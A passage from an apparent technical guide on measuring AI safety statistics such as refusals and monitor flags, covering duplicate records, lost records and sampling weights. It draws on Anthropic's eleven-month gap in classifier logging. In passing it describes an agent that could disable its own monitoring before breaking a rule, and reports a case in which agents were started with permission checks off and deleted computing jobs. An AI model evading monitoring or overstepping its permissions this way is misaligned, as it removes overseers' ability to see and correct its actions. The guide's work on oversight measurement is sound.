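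Agent software can also duplicate records by copying its own history. The GitHub user astarforbae reported a bug of this kind in *@ccusage/codex*, a tool that adds up usage of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Forking a session starts a new one with the full history of the old. If the first session used 100 units and the fork's total was 150, the tool reported 250 instead of 150 because it counted the first 100 twice. A count of refusals would be too high for the same reason if it included both histories in full.

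When a program resumes a session through Anthropic's Agent SDK, the reported cost now includes everything the session spent earlier, so Anthropic tells developers to read the latest figure instead of adding the figures up. Before version 2.1.277 of Claude Code, the reported cost started from zero on each resumed call, so adding the figures up was correct. A script written for the old version would double-count after the upgrade.

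Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, documentation from an open-source monitoring project, measures duplicate records in Claude Code's session transcripts on one development machine. Of 318,199 record identifiers, 1,533 (about 0.5%) appeared twice. In the ten files checked for a cause, Claude Code had written a block of records again just before compaction, when it replaces a long history with a summary. The copies had an altered `origin` field, which shows whether a person or the software triggered a step. As a result, a program that counted human triggers before removing copies could overcount them by up to 15%. One machine is a small sample, but it shows that the error in a particular count can be much larger than the overall duplicate rate.

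Which copy is kept also matters, because in 430 of the pairs the later copy contained less of a tool's output than the first. The timestamps were identical in every pair, so only the order of the lines showed which copy was the original.

Records can also share an identifier without being copies. Claude Code splits a model response across about two transcript lines on average. In main transcripts, nearly every line of a response includes the stop reason, but in transcripts from subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, only the last line does. If refusals follow this pattern, counting every line marked `refusal` could count one refusal in a main transcript several times. Keeping only the first line of each response would fix that but miss multi-line subagent refusals. Grouping lines by message identifier and reading the stop reason from the last line in each group would avoid both errors.

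### Chat histories that a monitor reads again

Chat applications typically send the whole conversation history with every request, which creates repetition that ordinary web services lack. When Apache SkyWalking captured Claude Code's requests, every call contained the whole history.

Suppose a user breaks a rule in message *k* of an *n*-turn conversation, and a monitor scores the full input on every turn. The monitor first sees the message at turn *k* and sees it again on every turn up to *n*. If it flags the message each time, the number of flags is

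*n* − *k* + 1

A violation in the third message of a ten-turn conversation produces eight flags. (The eight classifier refusals in the earlier ten-turn example are different, because each was a separate decision to decline a request.) If the violation is in the model's answer at turn *k* of an *n*-turn conversation, a monitor that reads only inputs first receives it one turn later and flags it *n* − *k* times. For agents, *n* is the number of model calls, which can far exceed the number of messages a person typed. For example, one of Apache SkyWalking's captures contained 15 requests for 6 turns.

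If the violation is equally likely to occur at any of the *n* turns, the mean number of flags is (*n* + 1)/2. The invented service's 500 violations would produce about 2,750 flags if each occurred in a different ten-turn conversation. If conversations with one violation grow from 5 turns to 20, the mean number of flags rises from 3 to 10.5, although users broke the rules no more often. Dividing by the number of requests doesn't solve the problem. The share of messages that break a rule falls from 20% to 5% here, but the share of requests that the monitor flags only falls from 60% to 52.5%.

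The monitor can report which message it flagged, so that the counting job counts each message only once. This removes repeated flags, but the monitor still gets another chance to flag a message each time it rereads it. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless message 1% of the time and each check is independent, a harmless message it reads eight times has a 7.7% chance of at least one false flag. Checks of the same text are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure is probably lower. The cleaner approach is to score only the newest message and use the rest of the conversation as context.

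Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, can also cause double counting. The summary may describe a flagged message closely enough to trigger a new flag, and a deduplication job that matches messages by their text would count that flag as a second violation.

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring can recognise a continuing conversation only if the customer uses certain features, such as OpenAI's own form of compaction. It can then block the conversation after a problem. Requests that don't use these features can still produce alerts, but OpenAI doesn't automatically stop the conversations they belong to. Customers who send such requests might receive several alerts about one conversation, so they should check for repeats before comparing their totals with anyone else's.

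### Choosing a key and a deduplication window

An idempotency key works only if the program that first records the event creates the key before first trying to send the record. If a collector assigns keys on arrival, each copy gets a different key. The key must also be unique across everything the job counts. Apache SkyWalking found that Claude Code's prompt identifiers can appear in both a main transcript and a subagent's, so a job that relied on them alone would merge separate activity.

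Missing identifiers are a common cause of errors when removing duplicates. In one pass over the main transcripts, Apache SkyWalking found that 28.6% of lines had no record identifier. A database query that groups rows by identifier would normally count all of these lines as a single record. Apache SkyWalking never treats a record without an identifier as a duplicate, which may leave some duplicates in but avoids accidentally deleting thousands of records.

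The team must then choose a deduplication window, which is how long to remember each key. A copy that arrives after the window ends counts as a new event. Anthropic waits at most 120 seconds between webhook attempts, so the two possible waits total at most four minutes, plus the time spent waiting for failed replies. OpenAI's webhooks need a window of more than 72 hours. Touffet and Olivier's system for measuring completeness keeps identifiers for only a few hours, which would be too short for a webhook that succeeds on the third day.

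Datadog has a good reason for the short window, because it stores hundreds of millions of identifiers per second. Safety events are far rarer. At 2,000 refusals a day, a year's worth of 16-byte keys takes up about 12 megabytes. A team that counts refusals can therefore keep its keys permanently, so that events replayed months later aren't counted twice.

### Matching by content

If records have no usable key, a team may compare their content. The simplest method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and treat records with the same hash as copies. This method misses copies that differ even slightly. In Apache SkyWalking's captures, some messages changed from a structured block to a plain string when Claude Code resent them, so hashes of the raw data would differ even though the words were the same. The team should convert messages to one standard format before hashing them.

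Over-merging is the more serious error. Suppose 300 people find a jailbreak prompt on a forum and send it to the invented service unchanged. Sixty of them send it a second time, 20 of them within the same minute. There are 360 real attempts, and the pipeline adds 36 copies.

| Counting rule | Attempts counted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | 396 | +10% |
| One per distinct text | 1 | −99.7% |
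| One per text and account | 300 | −17% |
| One per text, account and minute | 340 | −6% |
| One per original request identifier | 360 | 0% |

Removing duplicates by hashing the text is far worse than leaving them in. The error grows as a prompt spreads, because the count stays at one whether 300 people use it or 30,000. People are most likely to share a jailbreak that works, so this rule undercounts the attacks that matter most. The number of distinct texts is a useful rough count of prompts in circulation, but the team should report it separately from the number of attempts.

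Identical text is common in ordinary use too. In one conversation that Apache SkyWalking examined, 177 of 178 subagents began with exactly the same injected text. Deduplicating by a hash of the opening message would have merged those 177 into one record. If a service uses standard wording for refusals, hashing the response would likewise merge refusals of unrelated requests.

Near-duplicate matching merges records whose texts differ only slightly. One method divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across both, and merges the texts if the result exceeds a threshold. This catches copies of a message whose formatting has changed, but it is also more likely to merge records of separate events. Suppose two people use the same jailbreak template with 490 distinct words, and each adds a request of ten words that appear nowhere else in either text. The texts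 share 490 of 510 words, or 96%, so a 90% threshold would merge them even if one asks for malware and the other for a poison. Near-duplicate matching is better suited to finding groups of related attacks than to removing copies.

### What exactly-once processing leaves unsolved

Kafka's exactly-once guarantee doesn't generally cover writes to an outside database, so many teams allow duplicates in the pipeline and make the final write idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. For example, a table can reject any row whose key it already contains.

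If two copies of a record reach two workers at the same moment, each worker may check for the key, find nothing and write a row. A uniqueness rule enforced by the database prevents this. Touffet and Olivier instead give each worker its own share of the identifiers and have it process them one at a time. A crash can cause an undercount. If a job marks a key as seen and fails before it adds the refusal to the total, it will discard the re-sent record as a copy, and the refusal will never be counted. The job should save the key and the new total in one transaction.

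Spans from two libraries and repeated flags on one chat message will still get through, because their identifiers differ.

### Estimating the duplicate rate

If every record has a reliable key, an analyst can divide the number of records by the number of distinct keys to get the mean number of copies. Otherwise, the analyst should draw a random sample of records and search the full store for every copy of each one, using account, event time, request details and server logs. Searching only within a random 1% of records would miss almost all duplicate pairs, because the chance of keeping both members of a pair is 1 in 10,000.

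This method has a bias that is easy to miss. An event with four records is four times as likely to enter the sample as an event with one. To correct for this, the analyst gives each sampled record a weight of 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of records the event has in the store:

estimated events = total records × mean of 1/*c*

Suppose the store holds 2,300 refusal records, as in the earlier case of uneven copies, and the analyst samples 200. Of these, 150 have no other copy, 46 belong to pairs, and 4 belong to groups of four. The mean of 1/*c* is (150 + 23 + 1)/200, or 0.87, so the estimate is 2,001 refusals, close to the true figure of 2,000. Dividing 2,300 by the plain average of *c*, 1.29, would give 1,783.

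If the records were independent, the margin of error would be about 73 refusals either way. The real margin is wider because one lost acknowledgement duplicates a whole batch. Sampling separately from normal hours and known outages helps narrow it. The analyst should also repeat the exercise for requests that were not refused, since correcting the refusal rate requires the averages for both groups.

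### Checking the rule on a hand-labelled sample

The duplicate rate doesn't show whether a rule removes the right records. To find out, reviewers have to check some of its decisions against evidence the rule didn't use. If the rule compares text, for example, they can use server logs. Reviewers who see only two identical prompts are likely to repeat the rule's mistakes.

The team should sample separately from the records the rule removed and the records it kept. For each removed record, a reviewer decides whether it was a copy or a real event. For each kept record, the reviewer searches all the kept records for others of the same event and marks all but the first as missed copies. A second reviewer should label some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's answers, because frequent disagreement would mean that it is still unclear what counts as one event.

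Suppose a rule reduces the 2,300 refusal records to 1,940. Reviewers check 120 of the 360 removed records and find that 24, or 20%, were real refusals. They check 500 of the kept records and find 3 missed copies, or 0.6%. At those rates, the rule deleted about 72 real refusals and missed about 12 copies, so the corrected count is 1,940 + 72 − 12 = 2,000. The estimate of 12 missed copies is rough, since 3 cases in 500 are compatible with anything from about 2 to 34 in total.

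The team should publish both error rates, because errors that cancel out in the total may no longer cancel when a prompt goes viral or a connection fails. The sample should therefore include an outage and a day when many users sent the same prompt. The team should repeat the check whenever a software update changes how sessions or messages are recorded.

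## Detecting and measuring lost records

An analyst can find duplicate records by searching the store, but not lost ones. To measure loss, the analyst needs evidence from outside the store of how many records should have arrived. Knowing why records went missing also helps, because the cause determines whether the analyst can correct for the loss.

### How records disappear

Most queues hold a limited number of records. If records arrive faster than the next program can take them, the queue fills up and the software usually discards some, since few companies want logging delays to slow down their product. Crashes also destroy any records that a program is still holding in memory. A testing tool that saves its log only at the end of each run can lose the log of an entire run if it crashes in the last minute.

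Many programs reject or truncate records above a certain size. A refusal record may exceed the limit if it contains the whole conversation rather than just an identifier and stop reason. Truncated records are harder to notice than rejected ones because the store still holds a row for each. If the stop reason was at the end of the record, that row no longer shows the refusal.

Streaming creates a similar problem because the stop reason arrives near the end of the response. If the user closes the browser tab before then, an application that logs from the browser records part of an answer and no stop reason. A counting job that treats a blank stop reason as a normal answer will count some refusals as non-refusals. It is safer to log the stop reason on the server and report blank ones as a separate group.

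Stores also delete old records. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect campaigns in which each request looks harmless by itself. If an attacker spread a campaign evenly over 60 days, the store would never hold more than half of it at once. Different retention periods can also distort a rate. If a service keeps refusal records for 90 days and all other records for 30, a query for a day two months ago will return a refusal rate of 100%.

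A configuration flag can turn off recording for a group of users or a whole type of traffic. The loss may produce no error message, because the software is working as configured. Deliberate sampling also discards records, but at a known rate, so an analyst can correct for it.

### Random loss and loss under load

If a faulty connection drops 1% of records, regardless of their content or when the service sends them, statisticians call the lost records "missing completely at random". Of the invented service's 2,000 refusals, about 1,980 would reach the store, give or take four or five. Dividing the stored count by 0.99 gives a good estimate of the true count, and the refusal rate needs no correction.

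Overload is more harmful to safety counts because attackers often automate their requests. The invented service normally receives about 700 requests a minute and refuses one or two. Suppose an attacker adds 1,300 requests a minute for ten minutes, and the classifier refuses half of them. The queue is already full, and the pipeline can pass on only 1,000 records a minute, so it loses half of the 20,000 records from that period.

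| | Actual number | Number in the store | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests that day | 1,013,000 | 1,003,000 | 99.0% |
| Refusals that day | 8,500 | about 5,243 | about 62% |

Within those ten minutes, every record, refusals included, had the same chance of getting through the pipeline, but more than three quarters of the day's refusals happened in those minutes. As a result, the observed refusal rate is 0.52% instead of 0.84%. Dividing the refusal count by the day's overall completeness would barely help, since it gives about 5,300 refusals.

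An analyst who knows how many requests arrived each minute can estimate total refusals much more accurately. Half of the records from the ten bad minutes are missing, so counting each surviving refusal from those minutes twice brings the total back to about 8,500. Statisticians confusingly call this pattern "missing at random", meaning that the loss depends only on something the analyst can observe, in this case the minute.

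An overload can last much longer than the mistake that caused it. On 14 November 2024, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other organisations' websites, lost about 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers over roughly three and a half hours. Cloudflare (2024) explains that a program uses a configuration to decide which customers' logs to forward. A bug produced a blank configuration, which indicated that no customer wanted any logs. The team reversed the change in under five minutes.

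By then, a failsafe had made things worse. When the service was new, engineers had designed the forwarding program to send every customer's logs if its configuration was unavailable, so that none would be lost. By 2024, Cloudflare had far more customers. The next program in the chain kept a separate buffer for each customer, and it suddenly had about 40 times as many buffers as usual. It stopped responding, and the engineers had to reset and restart it. The program had protections against this kind of overload, but nobody had configured them. The team also hadn't regularly tested whether the rest of the system could cope when the failsafe took effect.

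Cloudflare sends customers about 4.5 trillion logs on a typical day. If traffic was steady, it lost roughly 360 billion logs during the outage, leaving the whole day's logs about 92% complete. A customer who counted refusals from these logs might have seen a drop of 8%, or of more than half if an attack fell during the outage. Correcting for only the five minutes of bad configuration would have missed nearly all of the loss.

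### Loss that depends on content

Whether a record is lost sometimes depends on what the analyst wants to count. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Weighting by time or customer doesn't reliably correct for this loss, because the missing records differ from the surviving ones in ways the stored data doesn't show.

Safety records are especially prone to this kind of loss. Some jailbreaks rely on extremely long prompts, which are more likely to exceed a size limit. Companies often exempt trusted groups, such as the people they pay to attack their models, from the usual safeguards, and a careless exemption can also turn off recording. An AI agent might also interfere with its own records. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its internal monitoring setup "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". If an agent disabled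 monitoring before breaking a rule, the count of violations would omit that one.

Filters that remove false alarms can have the same effect. Anthropic passes alerts from its internal monitors through a second-stage filter before researchers read them. thezvi reports that in Anthropic's tests this filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. The filter may be a sensible way to use a small team's time, but it makes the number of alerts that reach the team a poor measure of how often the monitored behaviour occurs, particularly if it tends to discard one kind of violation.

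### Eleven months of missing flags at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a large gap in the company's safety records. The gap concerned its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers.

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers were ineffective on the feedback platforms from then until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic writes that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable of the attackers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the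 models.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. Commentators agree that it turned off blocking, so the classifiers stopped no answers, and that it turned off the logging of classifier flags, which would normally send a conversation to reviewers. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The setting did not delete the conversations themselves, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had retained.

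The commentaries are less clear about whether the classifiers ran. The Next Web writes that they did not run on this traffic, but also refers to "flagged traffic", which suggests that they ran and the platform discarded their verdicts. ai.rud.is refers instead to traffic that "would have been flagged". The difference matters for designing an alarm, because a chart of how many requests the classifiers checked would have shown the problem immediately if they never ran, but would have looked normal if they ran and only their verdicts disappeared.

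In both cases, the store received no flags from these platforms for eleven months. A counting job would have reported zero, when the correct figure was "unknown". Comparing the number of transcripts with the number of conversations would not have revealed the fault either, because the transcripts were there. A classifier should record every check, including those that find nothing, so that a day with 400,000 checks and no flags can be distinguished from a day with no checks.

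To find out what it had missed, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human turn from the affected period for harmful biological content. The figures below come from The Next Web, except the number of red-teaming transcripts, which was calculated by subtraction. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
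| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

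The review is good evidence that the contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but it cannot recover the missing count. Sonnet 5 was following a prompt and may have flagged different conversations than the original classifiers would have. The review also counted transcripts, while the 133 million figure counts exchanges, so dividing 1,197 by 133 million would not give a meaningful rate.

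Even so, the 1,197 transcripts suggest a simple alarm for lost records. They average three or four a day over eleven months. If the original classifiers would have flagged conversations at anything like that rate, a full week without a flag should have prompted an investigation. A shorter gap might mean little, because red-teaming exercises probably produce flags in bursts.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February assessment, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempted from them. Tens of thousands of contractors in effect had such an exemption, but Anthropic had not vetted them. Anthropic now says that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk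 surface", and it has changed the February rating to "low". It also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. Keeping transcripts also let Anthropic search about 481 million of them for tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). If the feedback platforms had deleted conversations after 30 days, a review in April 2026 could have covered only about the last month of the gap.

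*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the site yage.ai, recommends that a setting that turns off blocking should never be able to turn off logging too. It also proposes an independent service that writes a receipt before letting each request through, recording the task's identifier and the configuration version in force. These receipts would let an analyst list every request that ran under the internal-use setting, even if the classifiers had recorded nothing.

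### Sequence numbers

A simple way to detect loss is to have each program number its records. If the store holds records 1 to 500 and 503 to 900 from one server, two records are missing or late. Each server needs its own series, with an identifier that changes when the program restarts. Otherwise, a new record 1 will look like a copy of the old one.

Gaps in the numbering can't reveal records missing from the end of a series. If a server crashes after sending record 900, nobody can tell from the store whether it had also created records 901 to 950. To limit this problem, the server can use a separate connection to regularly report the highest number it has used. The program must also assign the numbers before any filter or size limit takes effect. If it numbers only the records that pass a filter, the removed records will leave no gaps.

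Numbering refusals separately is the most useful step for a safety count. If the main series shows that 10,000 of the invented service's 1,000,000 records are missing, we still don't know how many of them were refusals. But if the refusal series ends at 2,000 and the store holds 1,980 of those numbers, exactly 20 refusals are missing. This requires one extra field on each refusal record.

### Matching against gateway or billing records

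Most large services already count requests outside the safety store. The gateway, which receives requests before they reach the model, keeps its own log, and the billing system records usage. An analyst can compare either record with the safety store.

The comparison should match individual request identifiers, because losses and duplicates can cancel out in the totals. Matching also produces a list of the missing requests. The analyst can then check whether those requests cluster in one hour, customer or type of client, which helps distinguish random loss from the more harmful kinds.

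If a provider doesn't charge for some refused requests, its billing system may have no record of them, so billing totals would be least reliable for the requests that matter to safety statistics. The analyst should also check that the comparison source is independent. If the gateway and the safety store both receive data through the same overloaded queue, they may lose the same records and still have matching counts.

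Matching cannot find traffic that bypasses both systems. A company therefore needs a list of every route people or programs can use to reach its models, including those for contractors, testers and staff. Anthropic's February assessment left out the feedback platforms, so even a perfect comparison for the routes it considered would have missed the problem.

### Following records through each segment

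Matching shows that records are missing but may not show where they disappeared. Datadog's system, which multiplies completeness across segments of the pipeline, can locate the loss. Touffet and Olivier explain that each tracked item has a unique identifier. The service in each segment sends a "create" message to a separate tracking system when the item enters, and an acknowledgement with the same identifier when it leaves.

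The tracking system ignores repeated messages about the same item so that duplicates don't hide losses. If ten items enter a segment, one disappears and another leaves twice, a plain count would be ten in and ten out. Counting each identifier once gives the correct output of nine. The system groups items into 60-second periods by when they first reached Datadog, using Datadog's clock because customers' clocks may be wrong. It also handles cases where an acknowledgement arrives before its create message.

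When a pipeline splits into branches, Datadog calculates overall completeness by weighting each branch by its volume. In Touffet and Olivier's example, 6,000 of 10,000 items take a branch with two services that are 98% and 96% complete, so about 94% of those items arrive. The other 4,000 all arrive, which brings overall completeness to about 96%. That is a fair average for all the items, but a safety team would need the figure for the branch its records take. If every refusal took the worse branch, only about 94% of refusals would arrive.

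To save money, Datadog tracks only some of the items and adjusts for the rest. That works for huge volumes of data but is risky for rare events. If the invented service, which has 2,000 refusals a day, tracked 1% of its records, it would follow about 20 refusals a day. Even if the pipeline were losing 5% of refusals, there would be a 36% chance that all 20 arrived and the loss went unnoticed that day. A service of this size can easily track every refusal.

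Datadog also kept its tracking system separate from the pipeline it measures. The system doesn't use Kafka, and it kept working during a major Kafka cluster failure. Its figures can still be wrong, so Datadog's engineers have a tool for overriding them when the tracker is faulty and the pipeline is healthy. A team that used such a tool for a published safety figure should record each override and its reason, since a mistaken override could conceal a real loss.

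### Test events and the rule of three

All these methods start with records that a program created. To check the whole path, including the classifier and its settings, a team can send test events, which are requests the classifier should decline, through the same route as real traffic. The team then checks whether each one produces a refusal record in the store. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regular tests of this kind and treats any planted violation that gets through as a sign that the safeguard failed.

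If a fault destroys every record, a single test event is enough to find it. One test from an ordinary contractor's account could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms on the first day. Tests through the public API would all have succeeded despite the gap, so every route needs its own tests. Test accounts should have the same settings as real users' accounts, because an account marked "internal" may be treated differently. The team can keep test events out of the published count by storing their identifiers in a separate list instead of labelling the requests.

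Partial loss requires more tests. If each record has a probability *p* of disappearing, and losses are independent, the chance that all *n* test events arrive is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each test event has an independent probability *p* of being lost, the probability that all *n* events arrive is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest loss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result. For small *p*, that rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). If 300 test events all arrive, the team can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 test events without a loss.

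Larger faults are much easier to find. In the earlier example, where the pipeline lost 30% of refusal records, nine test events would have had a 96% chance of revealing a loss. The rule of three no longer applies if any test events go missing. If 3 of 300 are lost, the estimated loss rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The timing of the tests also affects the estimate. Suppose the invented service sends one test refusal every five minutes, or 288 a day. Two of them would enter the overloaded pipeline during the ten-minute attack described earlier, and on average one would be lost. The team would estimate a loss rate of about 0.3%, although the pipeline lost 38% of the day's real refusals. Evenly spaced tests measure the average loss over time, but real refusals may be concentrated in the minutes when the loss rate is highest. The team should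 send extra tests during busy periods and estimate the loss for those periods separately.

The rule of three also applies to Anthropic's review. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 30 red-teaming transcripts they read, so at 95% confidence up to about 10% of the 378, or nearly 40 transcripts, could still have contained some. That is an upper limit, and there may well have been none. But the red-teaming group deserved attention because, according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

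Filters that remove data also need tests. thezvi describes an Anthropic filter meant to keep certain published transcripts of model misbehaviour out of its training data. The filter was misconfigured and let the transcripts through for several generations of models before anyone noticed. A count of documents removed would have been too low throughout that period. Planting a few documents that the filter should catch would probably have revealed the mistake.

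### Limits on the true count

Sometimes a team knows how many records are missing but not what they contained. It can still calculate the lowest and highest possible counts. If the store contains *S* refusals and *M* records are missing, then

*S* ≤ true number of refusals ≤ *S* + *M*

The lower limit assumes that no missing record was a refusal, and the upper limit assumes that they all were. Suppose 10,000 of the invented service's 1,000,000 records are missing and the store contains 1,980 refusals. The true number is then between 1,980 and 11,980, and the refusal rate is between 0.198% and 1.198%. This calculation assumes that the team has already removed duplicates.

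If the loss was random, the best estimate of refusals is 1,980 divided by 0.99, or 2,000. The upper limit, which assumes that every missing record was a refusal, is about six times as high, even though the store is 99% complete. That extreme is very unlikely, but ruling out a figure near it requires evidence about the cause of the loss. A publisher who reports only the 2,000 estimate is assuming that refusals were no more likely than other records to disappear, and should say so.

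Wide limits can also make a trend uncertain. If the store contains 1,980 refusals from Monday and 2,970 from Tuesday, the visible count has risen by 50%, but with 10,000 records missing on each day, the true number could have fallen. To keep the limits within 200 of each other, or 10% of the usual daily count, the service could lose no more than 200 of its million records, which would require 99.98% completeness.

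The team can often narrow the limits by sampling the missing requests. Suppose matching against the gateway identifies all 10,000 missing requests, and another system still has the responses. The team reads 300 randomly chosen responses and finds no refusals. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the missing requests, or 100, were refusals, so the upper limit falls from 11,980 to about 2,080. If the team had found 6 refusals in the 300, it would estimate 200 missing refusals and a true total of about 2,180, with a plausible range from about 2,050 to 2,410.

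None of this is possible without knowing how many records are missing. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and automated monitoring didn't cover those agents either. People discovered this when one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

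A count of harmful actions by unlogged agents would therefore have a lower limit of one and no upper limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. If its count of harmful actions then rises, part of the increase may come from actions that would previously have gone unrecorded.

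## Sampling records and weighting them back

When a pipeline deliberately keeps only a sample of records, an analyst can estimate the original number of events by counting each kept record as several. The estimate's margin of error is proportionally largest for rare events, and most events in safety statistics are rare.

### Head, tail and rate-limited sampling

Under head sampling, the software chooses whether to keep a trace when the request arrives. If it keeps 1% of requests at random, each kept trace stands for 100 requests, and the same factor applies to every span in the trace (Ertl, 2021, *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*). This choice happens before the classifier decides whether to decline the request, so head sampling can't favour refusals. The store keeps about 1% of refusals and 1% of everything else, so the refusal rate is still correct on average.

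Tail sampling selects traces after the collector has gathered their spans, so the operator can keep every trace with an error, or every slow one. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes a tool that does this. All spans of a trace must reach the same collector, which by default waits 30 seconds before keeping or dropping the trace. Holding that much data can take hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of memory, according to gouthamve.dev's *Sampling at scale with OpenTelemetry*, which draws on experience at the monitoring company Grafana Labs. Thirty seconds is also short for an AI agent. If an agent works for ten minutes and hits a refusal in the eighth, the collector may have already dropped the trace, and a rule to keep all refusals would miss that one.

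A rate limit keeps a fixed number of records per second or minute, so the chance of keeping each record falls as traffic rises. Suppose the invented service keeps seven requests a minute, which is 1% of its normal traffic of about 700. During the ten-minute attack in the previous section, traffic rises to about 2,000 a minute and the share kept falls to 0.35%. An analyst who counted every kept record as 100 requests would estimate about 4,300 refusals that day, when there were 8,500.

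gouthamve.dev warns that scaling up by a sampling rate doesn't work with rate-limited samplers. An analyst can sometimes rescue the count if a separate counter shows how many requests arrived each minute. Each record from the attack would then stand for 2,000/7, or about 286 requests. This assumes that the limiter picks at random within the minute. If it always keeps the first seven requests, an attacker's program that sends its requests on the minute will be overrepresented.

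### A shared random value and a rejection threshold

Several programs may handle parts of one request, and each may keep a different share of its spans. If they chose independently, few traces would be complete. OpenTelemetry's solution is consistent probability sampling, in which every program uses the same random number for a given trace. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, defines a 56-bit random value *R*, which can come from the trace's identifier. A program that wants to keep a fraction *p* of spans sets a rejection threshold

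*T* = (1 − *p*) × 2^56

and keeps a span if *R* is at least *T*. A trace that passes the test for 1% therefore also passes the test for 10%.

In OpenTelemetry's example, a front end keeps every span, a storage service keeps 1 in 10 and a cache keeps 1 in 1,000. If all three use the same random value *R* for each trace, 1 trace in 1,000 is complete, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they sample independently.

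Each kept span carries its threshold, from which a later program can calculate the adjusted count, the number of original spans that the kept one stands for:

adjusted count = 1/*p* = 2^56 / (2^56 − *T*)

Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* gives the example of a span with the threshold `fd70a4`, a base-16 number with its trailing zeros removed. This threshold corresponds to a sampling rate of about 1%, so the span represents about 100 spans.

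Later collectors can raise the threshold but not lower it, because they can't recover spans that an earlier program dropped. If a program keeps 10% of spans and a collector then applies the same 10% threshold to the same *R*, every span that passed the first test also passes the second, so each still represents 10 spans. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give a weight of 100. OpenTelemetry also defines a "proportional" sampler that does multiply the rates, so it is safer to calculate the weight from the threshold recorded on the span than from the configuration files.

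In OpenTelemetry, a sampler that can't determine the sampling probability must erase the threshold, which leaves the span's adjusted count undefined. Counting that span as one is a guess, usually an underestimate.

### Tools that count each kept span as one

A database query that counts rows gives every kept span a weight of one. Elastic points out that at 10% sampling, a chart built from that query can show a tenth of the real traffic.

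OpenTelemetry's span metrics connector, which turns spans into counters, used to make the same mistake. In early 2026 it counted each span "as exactly one", as yuanyuanzhao3 wrote in a GitHub request to change it, *Span Metrics Connector support for extrapolated metrics from tracestate ot.th*. Since version 0.148.0, in March 2026, the connector has read the threshold and added the span's adjusted count to the total. It rounds fractions up or down at random. At a 75% sampling rate, where each span stands for 1.33, it adds 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest. If a service was already sampling at 1% and recording thresholds, its charted refusal count would have risen about a hundredfold on the day of the upgrade.

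Spans without a valid threshold still count as one. OpenTelemetry's *Span Metrics Connector* (2026), documentation from April, lists the connector as alpha, an early stage of development. The connector can label each total as "extrapolated" or "counted", but this option is off by default, so one total can mix the two. Suppose the invented service keeps 1% of its spans, and half of its 2,000 refusals pass through a program that doesn't write thresholds. The connector would report about 1,010 refusals, because 10 spans would count as 100 each and another 10 would count as one each.

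Missing thresholds are common enough to check for. Elastic writes that until recently OpenTelemetry's main software kits had no ready-made way to record them, and describes adding one for Java, JavaScript and Python. As of September 2026, according to the *Tail Sampling Processor* entry in OpenTelemetry's component directory, that tool updates thresholds only if the operator turns on an alpha feature, available since version 0.154.0. Otherwise a trace kept under a 1% tail rule can still have a threshold that means 100%. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* records its sampling rate by design, but it is at an even earlier stage of development.

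A team can avoid the problem by counting before it samples. Datadog's *Welcome to the August 2026 edition of the OpenTelemetry News!* (2026) describes a setup that calculates metrics from all traffic before dropping about 98% of trace volume. gouthamve.dev recommends the same order for tail sampling. The default labels don't distinguish refusals from successes, though. The connector separates spans by service, name, kind and status code, and a refusal has the same status code as a success, so the team has to add the stop reason as a label.

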